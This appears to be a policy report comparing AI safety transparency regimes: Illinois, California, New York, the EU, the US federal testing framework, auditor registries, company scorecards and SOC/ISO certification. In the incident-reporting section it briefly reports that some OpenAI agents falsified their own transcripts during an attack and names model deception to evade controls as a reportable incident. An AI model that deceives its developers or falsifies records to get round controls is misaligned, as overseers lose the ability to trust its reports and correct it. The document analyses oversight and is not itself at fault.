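The Act also does not specify who writes the high-level summary that the developer must publish, and it does not require the auditor to approve it. Brundage and colleagues proposed having the auditor attest that any public summary is fair, and a developer could arrange this voluntarily. Without that attestation, readers should treat the summary as the company's own account and look for the auditor's verdict in the redacted report.

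### Who cuts, and on what grounds

The developer decides what to redact, without needing an official's prior approval. It may redact only what is necessary to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or US national security, or to comply with another law.

The Act also does not list ordinary confidential business information among the grounds for redaction, though it does list it among the reasons for restricting what an auditor may copy or carry away. A passage that is commercially sensitive but not a trade secret should therefore stay in the published version. In the Opus 4.6 report, METR found a passage of roughly this kind that Anthropic had labelled as intellectual property. A company would no doubt argue for a broad reading of "trade secret", and no court has yet interpreted the Act.

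The developer must describe "the character and justification" of each redaction in the published version and keep the redacted text for five years. The required description resembles the footnotes that Anthropic attached to its five redactions. But the developer must describe a redaction only as far as the reason for secrecy permits. If even naming the subject of a passage would help an attacker, the developer can say almost nothing about it.

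The auditor can partly check the developer's redactions. It is allowed to see the unredacted version of everything the developer publishes under the Act, and its audit covers the section that contains the redaction rule, so unjustified cuts to the framework should count as a deviation. Cuts to the auditor's own report are harder to check because the developer makes them after the auditor has signed it. The next year's auditor could object to them, but perhaps only twelve months later.

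### What only officials see

In Illinois, a large developer must send the emergency agency a summary of its assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of its models, normally every three months. This is one of two kinds of document that the state authorities receive but do not publish. The summaries cover models that the public may not know about, and the authorities must restrict access to staff with a specific need to know.

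Developers also have to report a "critical safety incident" within 72 hours of having good reason to believe that it occurred, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The 72-hour report contains the date, the reason the incident qualifies, and a short plain statement of what happened. Most of the qualifying categories require actual harm, such as a death or injury after a model escapes control. One exception is when a model deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows "materially increased catastrophic risk". The July attack on Hugging Face would probably have qualified only under that category, because some of OpenAI's agents had falsified their own transcripts, but lawyers could still have been disputing this well after the 72-hour deadline.

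These reports are exempt from freedom-of-information requests. The authorities may pass incident reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government and other state agencies. From 2029, the emergency agency must send the legislature and governor a yearly report with "anonymized and aggregated" information about incidents. Anonymity is difficult when the law covers so few companies. If the agency reports one loss-of-control incident in a year when the press has covered one, readers will guess which company was involved, and the agency may make its descriptions vaguer as a result.

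### The price of a false or missing statement

Only the attorney general can sue for a civil penalty, which is up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one, depending on severity. Violations include failing to publish a compliant document, skipping the audit, not reporting an incident and failing to follow the company's own framework. Members of the public cannot sue under the Act, even if they can show that a redaction was improper.

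A company faces the same penalty for a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk or about following the framework. The Act exempts statements made in good faith and on reasonable grounds, so Anthropic's mistaken answer to METR about its training would probably have been exempt.

A first penalty is at most 0.2 per cent of annual revenue for the smallest company that counts as a large frontier developer, with revenue of $500 million, and is trivial for the biggest developers. The fine matters less than the evidence a case might bring out. Cooley warns clients that audit reports may become "roadmaps for regulators" and that their findings may serve as evidence in investigations or litigation. That gives developers reason to take audits seriously and to redact heavily.

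### Developer X under the Illinois Act

Suppose Developer X is a large frontier developer and releases M in March 2028. On release day, X states in a transparency report that it ran every test its framework requires and acted on the results. The report summarizes the scores and the decisions that followed, in X's words. Unlike an ordinary press release, the report exposes X to a penalty if it is materially false.

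Later that year an auditor reads the files and finds that X ran one of the twelve required tests on an older version of M. The auditor has to decide whether this deviation is "material". If it is, the report must describe and explain the deviation, though X may cut test details if publishing them would endanger the public. If it isn't, the auditor can leave the deviation out, and the reader sees only that X "substantially complied".

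From a complete set of published documents, a reader would learn:

- what X's framework promises, and whether X has materially changed it;
- X's summary of M's results and of the outside evaluators' role;
- the auditor's verdict, method and conflicts of interest, and the kinds of records the auditor saw, unless X could justify cutting any of these;
- that X made cuts, and usually what sort of information is missing.

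The reader would not see M's answers, the scoring logs or the minutes of the release meeting, and could not tell whether M is safe. The auditor could ask for the computing records to check whether X had repeated a test and kept only the best score, but the Act does not specifically require this check. The reader's best clue to whether it was done is the description of the auditor's method. An auditor who lists only policies and interviews probably didn't check for repeated runs.

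Timing is another weakness. The Act requires publication within 30 days after the auditor finishes but sets no deadline for finishing, so the public may not read about M's release until X has already replaced M. X also has 30 days to publish a change to its framework. It could delete the twelfth test, release M the next day and announce the deletion three weeks later. It would have to justify the change publicly, but people would already be using M.

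X might also avoid the Illinois rules by following a federal standard. Under the Act, state officials can designate a federal law or guidance document as equivalent, and a developer that meets it counts as compliant with the Act to that extent. The federal standard must include incident reporting and independent audits at least roughly as strict as those in Illinois. The conditions do not explicitly mention publishing the audit report, so a court would have to decide whether "substantially equivalent" audits include publication.

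### California and New York

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, has been in force since 1 January 2026, and Illinois copied much of its text. The California law requires large developers to publish a framework and follow it, and to summarize their risk assessments in a transparency report for each new model. Developers make their own redactions on the same five grounds, but they must describe and justify them and keep the redacted text for five years.

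Under California's SB 53, developers send the state's Office of Emergency Services reports of critical safety incidents and summaries of the risks from internal use of their models. The law exempts both from the state's public records law. From 1 January 2027, the office must publish a yearly summary of incidents in anonymized and aggregated form, and outsiders will be able to see for the first time how much such summaries reveal. Levi and colleagues point out that developers have 15 days to report an incident in California, compared with 72 hours in New York and Illinois.

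California's SB 53 does not require an independent audit, so Developer X could announce that it ran all twelve tests and no outsider would have to look at the files. Where Illinois relies on an auditor, California has to rely on the threat of a penalty for false statements and the chance that an employee will come forward. The penalty is at most $1 million and does not increase for repeat offenders.

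Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025, and the legislature then amended it to resemble California's SB 53. It takes effect on 1 January 2027. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the California, New York and Illinois laws as versions of one template, but notes that New York's has no audits and no whistleblower provisions. Its publication duties are much the same as California's, requiring developers to publish a framework and a transparency report for each model. As in the other two states, developers send their incident reports and assessments of catastrophic risk to state officials.

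New York allows penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The bill the legislature originally passed in 2025 would have allowed up to $10 million and $30 million. New York also requires developers to register and disclose their owners, and Illinois adopted the same requirement.

Anyone can read what a developer publishes on its website, so the strictest state largely determines what the whole country can read. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* accordingly advises companies to reuse the documents they prepare for California and New York. From 2028, Californians will also be able to read the Illinois audit reports.

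### The European Union gives more to the regulator

The EU's arrangement is nearly the reverse of Illinois's. The regulator sees much more than the public does, and the public has a weaker claim to a safety summary than in Illinois.

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025, is voluntary. Companies sign it to show that they meet their duties under the AI Act. For a model that poses "systemic risk", a signatory gives the Commission's AI Office its safety framework and a Model Report. The Model Report contains the risk assessments, the safeguards, the company's reasons for thinking the remaining risk acceptable, and reports from any outside evaluators. The company may redact the Model Report it gives the AI Office only where national security law requires it.

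Under the Code, a signatory publishes summarized versions of its framework and Model Report, and only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risks. The signatory writes the summaries itself and may remove whatever would weaken its safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information. The exception for commercial information is wider than the trade-secrets exception in Illinois. The Code also lacks the rule that a company must describe and justify each cut, so a European reader may not know where text was removed.

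Article 78 of the AI Act requires the Commission, national authorities and others who apply the Act to protect trade secrets, source code, national security and the integrity of inspections and legal proceedings when handling the files they receive. They may ask only for strictly necessary information and must delete it when they no longer need it. These duties apply to the people who receive the documents and don't stop a developer from publishing its whole Model Report.

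The Commission's fines are much larger. Since August 2026 it has been able to fine a provider of general-purpose models up to 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, including for giving it incorrect or misleading information. For a company with a turnover of €10 billion, that is up to €300 million. These fines enforce the AI Act, which requires providers to publish a summary of their training data. The public safety summary comes from the Code, which the fines do not enforce, so it is unclear what a signatory would pay for leaving it out.

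If Developer X signed the Code, the AI Office could see that one test ran on an older version of M and ask why. The public would have to trust the office to notice. In Illinois, the public would have to trust the auditor instead, but could read most of the auditor's report.

### A federal framework without a public text

In June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order asking AI companies to give the federal government access to their most advanced models up to 30 days before release. The White House finished a framework for testing the models by 1 August. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reported on 3 August that officials would not disclose the framework's contents, who had seen it or when companies would use it.

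The White House's rules for testing AI models are not public, and neither the government nor the companies have to publish a review's outcome or even disclose that it took place, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. In September, Sam Altman chose to say that OpenAI had submitted its Astra model, and he called the process "productive". His remark doesn't reveal which tests the government ran or whether Astra did well on them.

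The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a testing unit in the Commerce Department, used to publish assessments of models. Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow* reports that, according to people familiar with the matter, administration officials told CAISI to stop publishing while they carried out the executive order. CAISI kept testing models internally.

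Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, requested the framework in August under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), which lets anyone ask for federal records. It sued four offices on 1 September. *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026) explained that the nonprofit wanted the text, the names of the participating companies and the legal basis for the scheme. The White House's science office soon handed over 132 pages. *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026) reported that nearly all of their substance was redacted.

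The government then refused the main documents outright, despite an agreement it had made with Protect Democracy in September, as The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) describes the letter of 30 October and the index that came with it, which lists each withheld record and the legal ground for secrecy. The 30 records run to 60 pages:

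- the framework itself, seven pages dated 31 July, which the government withheld on grounds that include national security and the confidentiality of its own deliberations;
- a draft executive order of 24 May, also seven pages, which the government identified as the record on its legal authority and withheld as privileged;
- 28 messages to AI companies, 46 pages in all, about the "trusted partners" that may use a model before its release, which the government withheld partly because it had derived the names from confidential customer lists.

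The index discloses little more than titles, dates and page counts, but it shows that the framework for reviewing the most powerful AI models is seven pages long. Bot Mutiny found no court ruling on whether the government's grounds are valid.

### Can a secret test reassure anyone?

The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argues that secret government reviews of AI models defeat their own purpose, which is to give the public a second opinion on developers' safety claims. It says that if nobody outside knows the criteria, the evaluators or the results, people must take the word of the White House and the companies, and some will suspect that political favour decided which models were approved or refused. Aya Ibrahim of the AI Now Institute, which is usually well to Cato's left, adds that the public cannot judge whether the benchmarks are relevant or good.

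Secrecy may also favour companies that already know the rules, since a small company cannot prepare for criteria it has never seen. Stan (2026) reported in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that the big developers had read the framework, while open-source developers were largely left out of the preview.

In a letter quoted by Bot Mutiny, the government answers that disclosure "reasonably could be expected to cause grave damage to national security". Semafor's *View* gives a fuller defence. It concedes that nobody would accept secret tests for cars or medicines, but argues that the science of AI safety is too young to certify any model as safe. It argues that the framework mainly gives the government a head start on new capabilities, which could help it attack and defend computer networks, and that a state would want to keep this head start private anyway.

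There is a reasonable case for withholding test results. If a model can break into a common type of server, publishing that before anyone has repaired the servers helps criminals. There is also a decent case for withholding the test questions and perhaps the list of trusted partners, since thieves could use the list to choose whom to target for early access. The case for withholding the definition of a covered model, the general criteria and the legal basis is much weaker. Cato accepts secrecy for details that would help a cyberattack and asks only for the rest to be published.

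Under Semafor's defence, the framework exists to inform the government and cannot certify safety, so a developer that mentions its review tells the public nothing about whether its model is safe. An official could tell the public more, without releasing any test questions, by signing a short public notice that gives the model's name and version, the date, the broad subjects tested, and whether the government asked for changes.

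### The White House accord

The accord of 29 September 2026 does not fill this gap. Trump and the heads of six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed it at the White House. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press report *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) and other outlets. The accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it, though Trump called it "morally binding".

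The contract between each company and its auditor therefore mostly determines what the public sees under the accord. OpenAI presented its agreements with METR and three other assessors as fulfilling the accord, but another signatory could choose an auditor that publishes nothing. If Developer X signed the accord and then ignored it, the only consequence would be damage to its reputation if someone found out.

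| Regime | What must be public | What goes only to the state | Who decides on redactions | Cost of a false or missing statement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 (audits from 2028) | Framework, transparency reports, audit summary and redacted audit report | Incident reports, summaries of internal-use risk | Developer, on listed grounds, with a description of each cut | Up to $1 million, then $3 million |
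| California SB 53 (in force) | Framework, transparency reports | Incident reports, summaries of internal-use risk | Developer, on the same grounds | Up to $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act (from 2027) | Framework, transparency reports | Incident reports, risk assessments | Developer, under a law built on the same template | Up to $1 million, then $3 million |
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Training-data summary; for signatories, safety summaries where necessary | Full framework and Model Report | Developer, for the public version | Up to 3% of turnover or €15 million under the Act; unclear for a missing safety summary |
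| White House accord | No legal duty | No legal duty | Company and auditor, by contract | No legal penalty |
| Federal testing framework | No duty to publish results or participation | The model, if the company volunteers it | Government, subject to FOIA and the courts | Unknown, because the text is secret |

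## What public registers and scorecards exist for AI developers and their auditors?

California, New York and Illinois require AI developers to publish their safety documents on their own websites. To compare developers or check that an auditor is genuine, a reader needs a list that someone else maintains. Governments and international bodies have started or planned several such lists, which differ mainly in what they include.

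| Listed | Main example | What a reader can look up | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auditors | California's AI Auditor Registry, due by December 2027 | The auditor's name, services, standards and procedure | Clients, findings, complaints |
| Developers | Registration in New York and Illinois | At most, who the company is and who owns it | Tests, audits, broken promises |
| Systems and models | The EU database of high-risk systems | Provider, purpose, market status, any certificate | How the provider behaved; most police and border systems |
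| Conduct | Company reports under the G7's Hiroshima process | The company's own account of its practices | Any outside check of that account |

Most of these registers record identities and filings. None shows which audits each developer underwent, what exceptions the auditors found and whether the developer fixed them. Researchers have tried to fill this gap with scorecards compiled from public evidence.

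### California's register of auditors

Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws about auditors on 9 September 2026. AB 1405 sets up a register that auditors must join, and SB 813 lets the state give some of them a further credential.

Under California's AB 1405 as enacted, any individual or business that assesses AI systems or models for someone else is an AI auditor (CalMatters, *AB 1405*, 2026). From 1 January 2029, nobody may offer, sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" without registering with the state's Government Operations Agency. An audit is covered if it assesses the internal controls, processes or systems that a company needs in order to comply with state law.

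This leaves out some of the work from which the public has learned most about developers. METR's reviews of Anthropic's sabotage reports judged whether an argument about risk was sound, which may not count as assessing compliance with a law. An auditor doing an Illinois audit from an office in San Francisco may not need to register either, if "state law" means California law, as it probably does. An auditor who checks whether Developer X ran its twelve required tests would probably have to register, because SB 53 obliges large developers to follow their own safety frameworks.

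The agency must give each auditor a registration number and publish it with the information the auditor supplied:

- business name and contact details;
- the California laws or regulations under which it conducts audits;
- any relevant certifications or accreditations;
- a description of itself and its services, in at most 500 words;
- a standard operating procedure, which names the standards it applies and gives the basis for any claim that its methods are accurate, reliable or valid.

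A sceptical reader will probably find the operating procedure most useful, because it commits the auditor to a method that someone can later compare with its work. The auditor may remove trade secrets from the procedure, and AB 1405 does not require it to describe or justify the cuts, although California and Illinois require this of developers. Auditors have 90 days to report a change that makes their published information materially inaccurate or incomplete. The agency must state prominently that registration is not an endorsement, but auditors must show their registration number in advertisements, and customers may still take the number as an endorsement.

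### Where the audit report goes

The audit report contains most of what a reader would want to know about a developer's conduct. AB 1405 requires the report to state the audit's scope and objectives, its results and the documentation behind them. Where appropriate, the auditor describes measures that would reasonably address each deficiency. The report must also cover whether the company followed its internal safety standards, to the extent that they fall within the audit's scope.

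The report must also describe the audit's limitations, including anything within the scope that the auditor did not assess and any material gaps in evidence or access. If Developer X refused to hand over its computing records, the auditor would have to disclose the refusal in the report if the gap was material. The auditor signs and dates a statement that the audit followed the law. Licensed accountants can satisfy these rules by covering the same subject matter and following their own profession's standards.

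The auditor gives this report to the company it audited. AB 1405 does not require either of them to publish it or send it to the state. The auditor must keep the report and its supporting documentation for at least ten years, and the agency may obtain information it reasonably needs to investigate a complaint. An earlier draft would have restricted auditors from disclosing confidential information. The legislature dropped that clause, so the contract between the auditor and the developer will largely determine what the auditor may publish, as it did in METR's case.

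Suppose Developer X hires a registered auditor in 2029, and the auditor finds that one required test ran on an older version of model M. The auditor explains the exception in a report to X. The public register shows the auditor's name, number and procedure, but not that X was a client. X could keep the report private, hire a second auditor with a narrower scope and announce only the better result. A reader could confirm that the second auditor was registered but would have no reason to look for the first.

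### Complaints and removal

Anyone can report an auditor's misconduct through the agency's website. The agency keeps each report for as long as the auditor stays registered, plus ten years, and shares it with other state agencies when enforcement requires it. It may investigate but does not have to. The agency can remove an auditor from the register for a violation and refer the case to the attorney general. Before removing an auditor, it gives them written notice and a reasonable chance to fix the problem or contest the decision. Complaints about licensed accountants go to the California Board of Accountancy, which investigates and reports back.

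An auditor's employees are well placed to notice a careless or dishonest audit. The law forbids the auditor from using employment contracts or any other means to stop them from complaining, and from retaliating against them if they do.

AB 1405 does not require complaints to appear on the public register, nor does it require a list of auditors the agency has removed or the reasons for their removal. A removed auditor's entry could be deleted without explanation, leaving customers of its past clients unaware that they should reconsider its old reports. The agency can adopt further regulations, so it could probably correct this without a new law.

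### Designated verification organizations

SB 813 creates the voluntary credential. The agency can designate an auditor as an independent verification organization (IVO) if it has demonstrated expertise in assessing the risks of AI systems and choosing metrics and methods to do so. According to the enacted text in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), applicants must submit their qualifications and the benchmarks, technologies and methods they propose to use. The agency must also consider their technical staff, their conflicts of interest and their independence from the companies they assess. An IVO may charge those companies market rates, but its fee cannot depend on the result.

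The agency must write procedures for suspending or ending a designation. It must consider misrepresentations, conflicts of interest, poor documentation and cybersecurity lapses, among other failings. The law sets no expiry date for a designation. It requires the agency to publish its criteria but does not expressly require a list of the organizations that meet them. The agency would presumably publish one anyway.

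Each IVO reports to the agency and the legislature every year, starting no sooner than 12 months after its designation. The report summarizes the IVO's standards and methods. It also describes any changes to the information in its application and any changes to its governance or funding that affect its independence. An IVO can redact on the same grounds as a developer under SB 53, but it must describe and justify the redactions in any published version. The report does not have to name the companies the IVO assessed or give any results.

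Under earlier versions of SB 813, the public would have learned more about the models themselves. One version would have had private bodies certify models as safe and withdraw certificates from models that no longer met their requirements. Another would have had IVOs report each year on whether existing safeguards were adequate for the risks they observed. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026) describes a June 2026 version with a new state commission, which would have published a minimum standard for legal compliance and a stricter one for safety. The enacted law has no commission and no certificates for models.

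The legal value of passing an assessment shrank too. At first, certification would have been an affirmative defence, which can defeat a lawsuit over harm caused by a model. A later draft reduced this to a presumption that the developer had taken reasonable care, but an injured person could rebut it. Under the enacted text, the fact that an audit followed a standard identified under the law is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case.

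A law firm's summary on Mondaq calls the meaning of this phrase unclear but suggests that courts may treat an audit as a mitigating factor. An audit could also help the injured person, since one that found a defect may show that the developer knew about it. The clause is also hard to apply because the legislature deleted the commission that would have written the standards, so developers will have to wait for the agency to identify which standards count.

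SB 813 does not require any developer to hire an independent verification organization (IVO) or undergo an audit. BSA, a software industry group, opposed the bill as premature and argued that it did not do enough to ensure that the organizations the state designated would be competent and credible. That criticism has some merit until the agency publishes its criteria.

### When California's scheme begins

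The statutes gave the agency until 1 January 2028 to write the IVO rules and until 1 January 2029 to open the auditor register. On 18 September 2026, Newsom moved both deadlines earlier through the State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), which sets 1 May 2027 for the IVO rules and 1 December 2027 for the register. The summary on Mondaq gives the register's deadline as May in one place, which conflicts with the order.

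By the December date, the agency must also begin issuing registration numbers and publishing auditors' details. Under the order, the ban on unregistered audits still starts on 1 January 2029, so for about 13 months an auditor missing from the register will not necessarily be breaking the law. The rules may change again before then. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* reported that an expert panel has recommended that California license its auditors.

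### Developer registration in New York and Illinois

New York registers AI developers. Under the New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026), a section of the state's business law, a large frontier developer must have a current disclosure statement to develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state. It must renew the statement every two years, or sooner if the model changes owner or the information changes materially. It also pays a share of the scheme's running costs.

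New York opened its registration portal for AI developers on 10 November 2026, according to Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026), and developers have until 1 January 2027 to register. The Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT), part of the state's financial regulator, runs the registry. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* reports that the state may act against companies that do not register, but that a spokesperson declined to explain how.

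Cybersecurity Law Report's *Preparing for Compliance With the NY Raise Act* describes the disclosure statement as listing the company's identity and contact information, plus its ownership if the company is privately or closely held. Even if New York publishes every statement in full, readers will learn who controls Developer X but not how X tested M. Ownership information is still useful for finding conflicts of interest, such as an investor's stakes in both a developer and its auditor.

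The list of developers registered in Illinois will largely overlap with New York's, because both states use the same thresholds for revenue and computing power. The redacted audit reports that Illinois requires will contain more about conduct, but anyone comparing developers will have to collect the reports from each company's website.

New York may produce some information about conduct in other ways. WRFA's *AI Developers Required To Register With NYS, Follow Strict Guidelines* reports that DIGIT will publish an annual summary of the incident reports it receives, with observations about the safety of frontier models. Members of the public can also report suspected incidents, so DIGIT will not rely only on what developers report. A new research centre at Binghamton University will independently evaluate advanced systems and help DIGIT review companies' safety frameworks. If the centre publishes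 its evaluations by company, New York will have something closer to a register of conduct than any other state.

### The EU database of high-risk systems

The European Union's AI Act creates a database of AI systems that it classes as high-risk because of their use, such as in hiring, education or access to public benefits. Before putting such a system on the market, the provider enters its own name, the system's name and intended purpose, and a short description of the data and logic the system uses. The entry also shows whether the system is still on the market or has been recalled. If an outside body has certified the system, the provider adds the certificate's number and expiry date, so an expired certificate would be easy to spot. Few of the registers planned for AI make this easy.

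Providers of systems for law enforcement, migration, asylum and border control register them in a secure section that only the Commission and certain national authorities can read, and they enter less information there. The public therefore sees the least about systems a state can use to detain or deport people. The police have a reason to hide which tools they use against suspects, but closing the whole section also hides the number of systems and the names of their suppliers. Disclosing those might do little harm. Systems for critical infrastructure go into national registers instead.

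The database will be of limited use for some time because the EU amended the AI Act in July 2026 and postponed the duties for these systems from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The delay gives companies time to prepare but leaves the public without entries for systems already in use.

A general-purpose model such as M does not go into this database, although a recruitment tool built on M might. The Act separately requires the Commission to publish a list of general-purpose models that pose systemic risk. Being listed shows that a model is powerful enough to fall under the stricter rules, but not whether its developer obeyed them.

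### Company reports under the Hiroshima process

The Hiroshima process began in 2023, when the G7 governments agreed on a voluntary code of conduct for organizations that develop advanced AI. The OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries, runs the process's reporting scheme. Participants answer a common questionnaire on subjects such as how they identify risks, secure their systems and govern themselves, and the OECD publishes the answers online. The first 20 reports appeared in April 2025. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI took part, along with much smaller organizations, including a preparatory school.

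These reports describe conduct, and their common questions make them easier to compare than companies' own announcements. They are still self-attestations, and the OECD does not audit the practices they describe. A company can report that it tests its models before release without listing the tests it skipped, and if it reports that it ran every test, readers have only its word. Participation is also voluntary, so an absent company may have poor practices or may simply have chosen not to report.

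### Earlier proposals for national model registries

*It's Time to Create a National Registry for Large AI Models* (Hadfield, Cuéllar and O'Reilly, 2023) proposed registering individual models rather than companies. Developers would register their largest models with a government agency, so that officials would know what was being built. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 put a related idea into practice. Companies training a model with more than 10²⁶ operations had to report to the Commerce Department on the training, their protection of the weights and the results of safety tests. The reports went only to the government, and President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

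McKernon, Glasser, Cheng and colleagues (2024) set out a fuller design in *AI Model Registries*. Developers would report a model's architecture, its size, and the computing power and data they used to train it. The paper also discusses which safety evaluations to include. It suggests enforcing registration through fines, court orders and a rule that other businesses may use only registered models.

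That last measure would require at least a small part of the registry to be public, since businesses cannot avoid unregistered models unless they can check whether a model is registered. A model's name, version, developer and registration status would be enough. The paper's promise to protect intellectual property implies that the government would keep architecture and training details, which competitors most want, confidential. Such a registry would mainly inform officials. A member of the public could confirm that M was registered, but would need another public field to learn whether Developer X had tested it.

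### Scoring companies from public evidence

Researchers can use public evidence to score companies without their cooperation. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored the 16 companies that signed the Biden White House's voluntary commitments, first announced in July 2023. It turned the eight commitments into 30 indicators and looked for public evidence that each company had met them.

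OpenAI scored highest, with 83 per cent, while the average was a little over half. The companies did worst on their promise to protect unreleased model weights, where the average was 17 per cent and 11 of the 16 scored zero. Because the weights are their most valuable asset, many of those that scored zero probably had some protection in place but had published nothing about it that met the criteria.

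In the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index, a panel of experts grades companies using public evidence and the companies' answers to a survey. In the December 2025 edition, Anthropic and OpenAI received a C+ and Google DeepMind a C. The other five companies (xAI, Z.ai, Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud) received a D or D−. No company scored above a D for its plans to control AI that might surpass humans. The grades are easy to understand, but they depend on the panel's view of good practice.

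Researchers at Stanford and other universities compile the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which awards companies up to 100 points for disclosing information about a model's data, training, use and effects. The average score fell to about 40 in the 2025 edition, from 58 the year before, though the researchers had also changed some of the questions. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. The index is meant to measure only transparency, so a higher score does not show that a company behaves better or that its model is safer.

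### Does silence count against a company?

A scorer who finds no evidence of a test can't tell whether the company skipped it or ran it without disclosing it. If Developer X runs twelve tests and publishes nothing, while a competitor runs three weak ones and publishes all of them, a scorecard built from public evidence will rank the competitor higher. Companies that care about their scores may put more effort into publishing documents than into testing.

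The usual reply is that silence is evidence of a poor record, because a company with a good one has every reason to show it. This argument is strongest when the company made its promise publicly, as the 16 signatories did. Wang and colleagues argue that companies that make public commitments should disclose how they meet them, in a form others can verify. A company that refuses has arguably failed at disclosure, even if its engineers did excellent work.

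A company's silence is stronger evidence of a poor record when companies with good records usually publish. Suppose 60 out of 100 companies protect their model weights. If 80 per cent of those 60 publish evidence, 12 stay silent, along with the 40 that have nothing to publish. A silent company then has a 23 per cent chance (12 out of 52) of protecting its weights. If only 20 per cent of the 60 publish because of security fears, 48 stay silent and the chance rises to 55 per cent (48 out of 88), only slightly below the 60 per cent a reader would have assumed before checking who had published.

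Silence about weight security is weak evidence of poor security, since even a careful company might withhold details that could help a thief. Silence about which tests a company requires is more suspicious, because the company has little to lose by publishing the list. A single percentage or letter grade hides this difference, but a scorecard could show it by marking an indicator as "no evidence found" and stating whether the company had a plausible reason to withhold the information.

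## How do older certification and inspection regimes publish results while keeping files closed?

Regimes in information security, accounting and arms control have had longer than the AI registers to work out how much of a confidential check to make public. Five of them can be compared on the same points.

| Regime | What the checker examines | What the public sees | Who may read the file | How long a result stands | What follows a false one |
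|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SOC 2 and SOC 3 | A company's security and related controls | An auditor's opinion, if the company orders a SOC 3 report | Customers and regulators get the detailed report; the auditor keeps the working papers | No fixed expiry; covers one date or a past period | Contract claims; discipline of the auditor |
| ISO certificates | A management system | Holder, standard, scope and dates | The certifying body and the body that accredits it | Usually three years, with yearly checks | Suspension or withdrawal |
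| PCAOB inspections | Selected audits and an audit firm's quality control | Deficient audits without clients' names; some quality-control criticisms | The PCAOB, the SEC and the firm | Until the next inspection, in one to three years | Referral for enforcement |
| IAEA safeguards | Nuclear material and sites in a state | Yearly conclusions for groups of states | Agency staff who need it; the Board gets reports | One year | Possible referral to the UN Security Council |
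| US secure-software form | Usually nothing; the producer attests | Nothing, unless the producer posts the form | The agency that buys the software | Until the producer's practices change | Possible prosecution for a false statement |

### SOC reports give customers the exceptions

Customers of a cloud company want to know whether it protects their data, but the company can't let each of them inspect its servers, so it hires an accounting firm to examine its controls, which are measures such as cancelling a former employee's password. The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants sets the rules for the firm's reports, called System and Organization Controls (SOC) reports.

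According to the accounting firm Moss Adams, a Type 1 report covers the company's description of its system and the design of its controls. A Type 2 report also covers whether the controls worked in practice. Suppose Developer X requires two engineers to approve any access to model M's weights. For a Type 1 report, the auditor checks on a single date that the rule exists and would work if people followed it. For a Type 2 report, the auditor samples access requests from a longer period, often six months or a year, and checks each for both approvals.

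If two requests in a sample of 25 had only one approval, the auditor lists them as exceptions next to a description of the test. The audited company can add an explanation. The auditor then decides whether the exceptions are serious enough to qualify the overall opinion. Because a report with a clean opinion may still contain several exceptions, a careful customer reads the list of tests first.

X chooses which system the auditor examines and which subjects to include besides security, such as privacy or confidentiality. It could commission a report on its chat service and leave out the research computers that hold M's weights. It can also exclude a subcontractor, such as the owner of its data centre, as long as the report discloses the exclusion. A company that wants to cover its whole security programme can order a separate SOC for Cybersecurity report, which RSM Canada lists alongside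 the other SOC reports.

According to Moss Adams, only the company's management, its current and prospective customers, those customers' accountants and regulators may receive a SOC 2 report. For everyone else, the company can post a SOC 3 report on its website. GBQ's *SOC Reporting Services* describes SOC 3 as a high-level public summary of a SOC 2 Type 2 audit. It describes the system in less detail than a SOC 2 report and, according to Baker Tilly's *What is a SOC report and why is it important*, leaves out the auditor's tests and their results.

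A member of the public reading X's SOC 3 report can't tell whether the auditor found no exceptions or six. The report does include the auditor's own opinion, whereas Illinois will let a developer publish a summary of its audit that the auditor has not approved.

SOC reports have no official expiry date, but a Type 2 report covering 2027 gives no assurance about January 2028. Companies often fill the gap with a "bridge letter" in which management states that nothing important has changed, so the customer relies on self-attestation for those months. If the report turns out to be wrong, the customer may have a claim under its contract, and a state accountancy board can discipline a careless auditor.

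### An ISO certificate covers a management system

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) writes standards but leaves certification to private bodies, which national accreditation bodies check. ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, is the standard for AI management systems, meaning the policies, responsibilities, risk assessments and reviews an organization uses to govern its AI work.

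The certifier reads the organization's documents and then looks for evidence that staff follow them. A certificate normally lasts three years, and the certifier comes back at least once a year to check that the system still works. If it doesn't, the certifier can suspend or withdraw the certificate.

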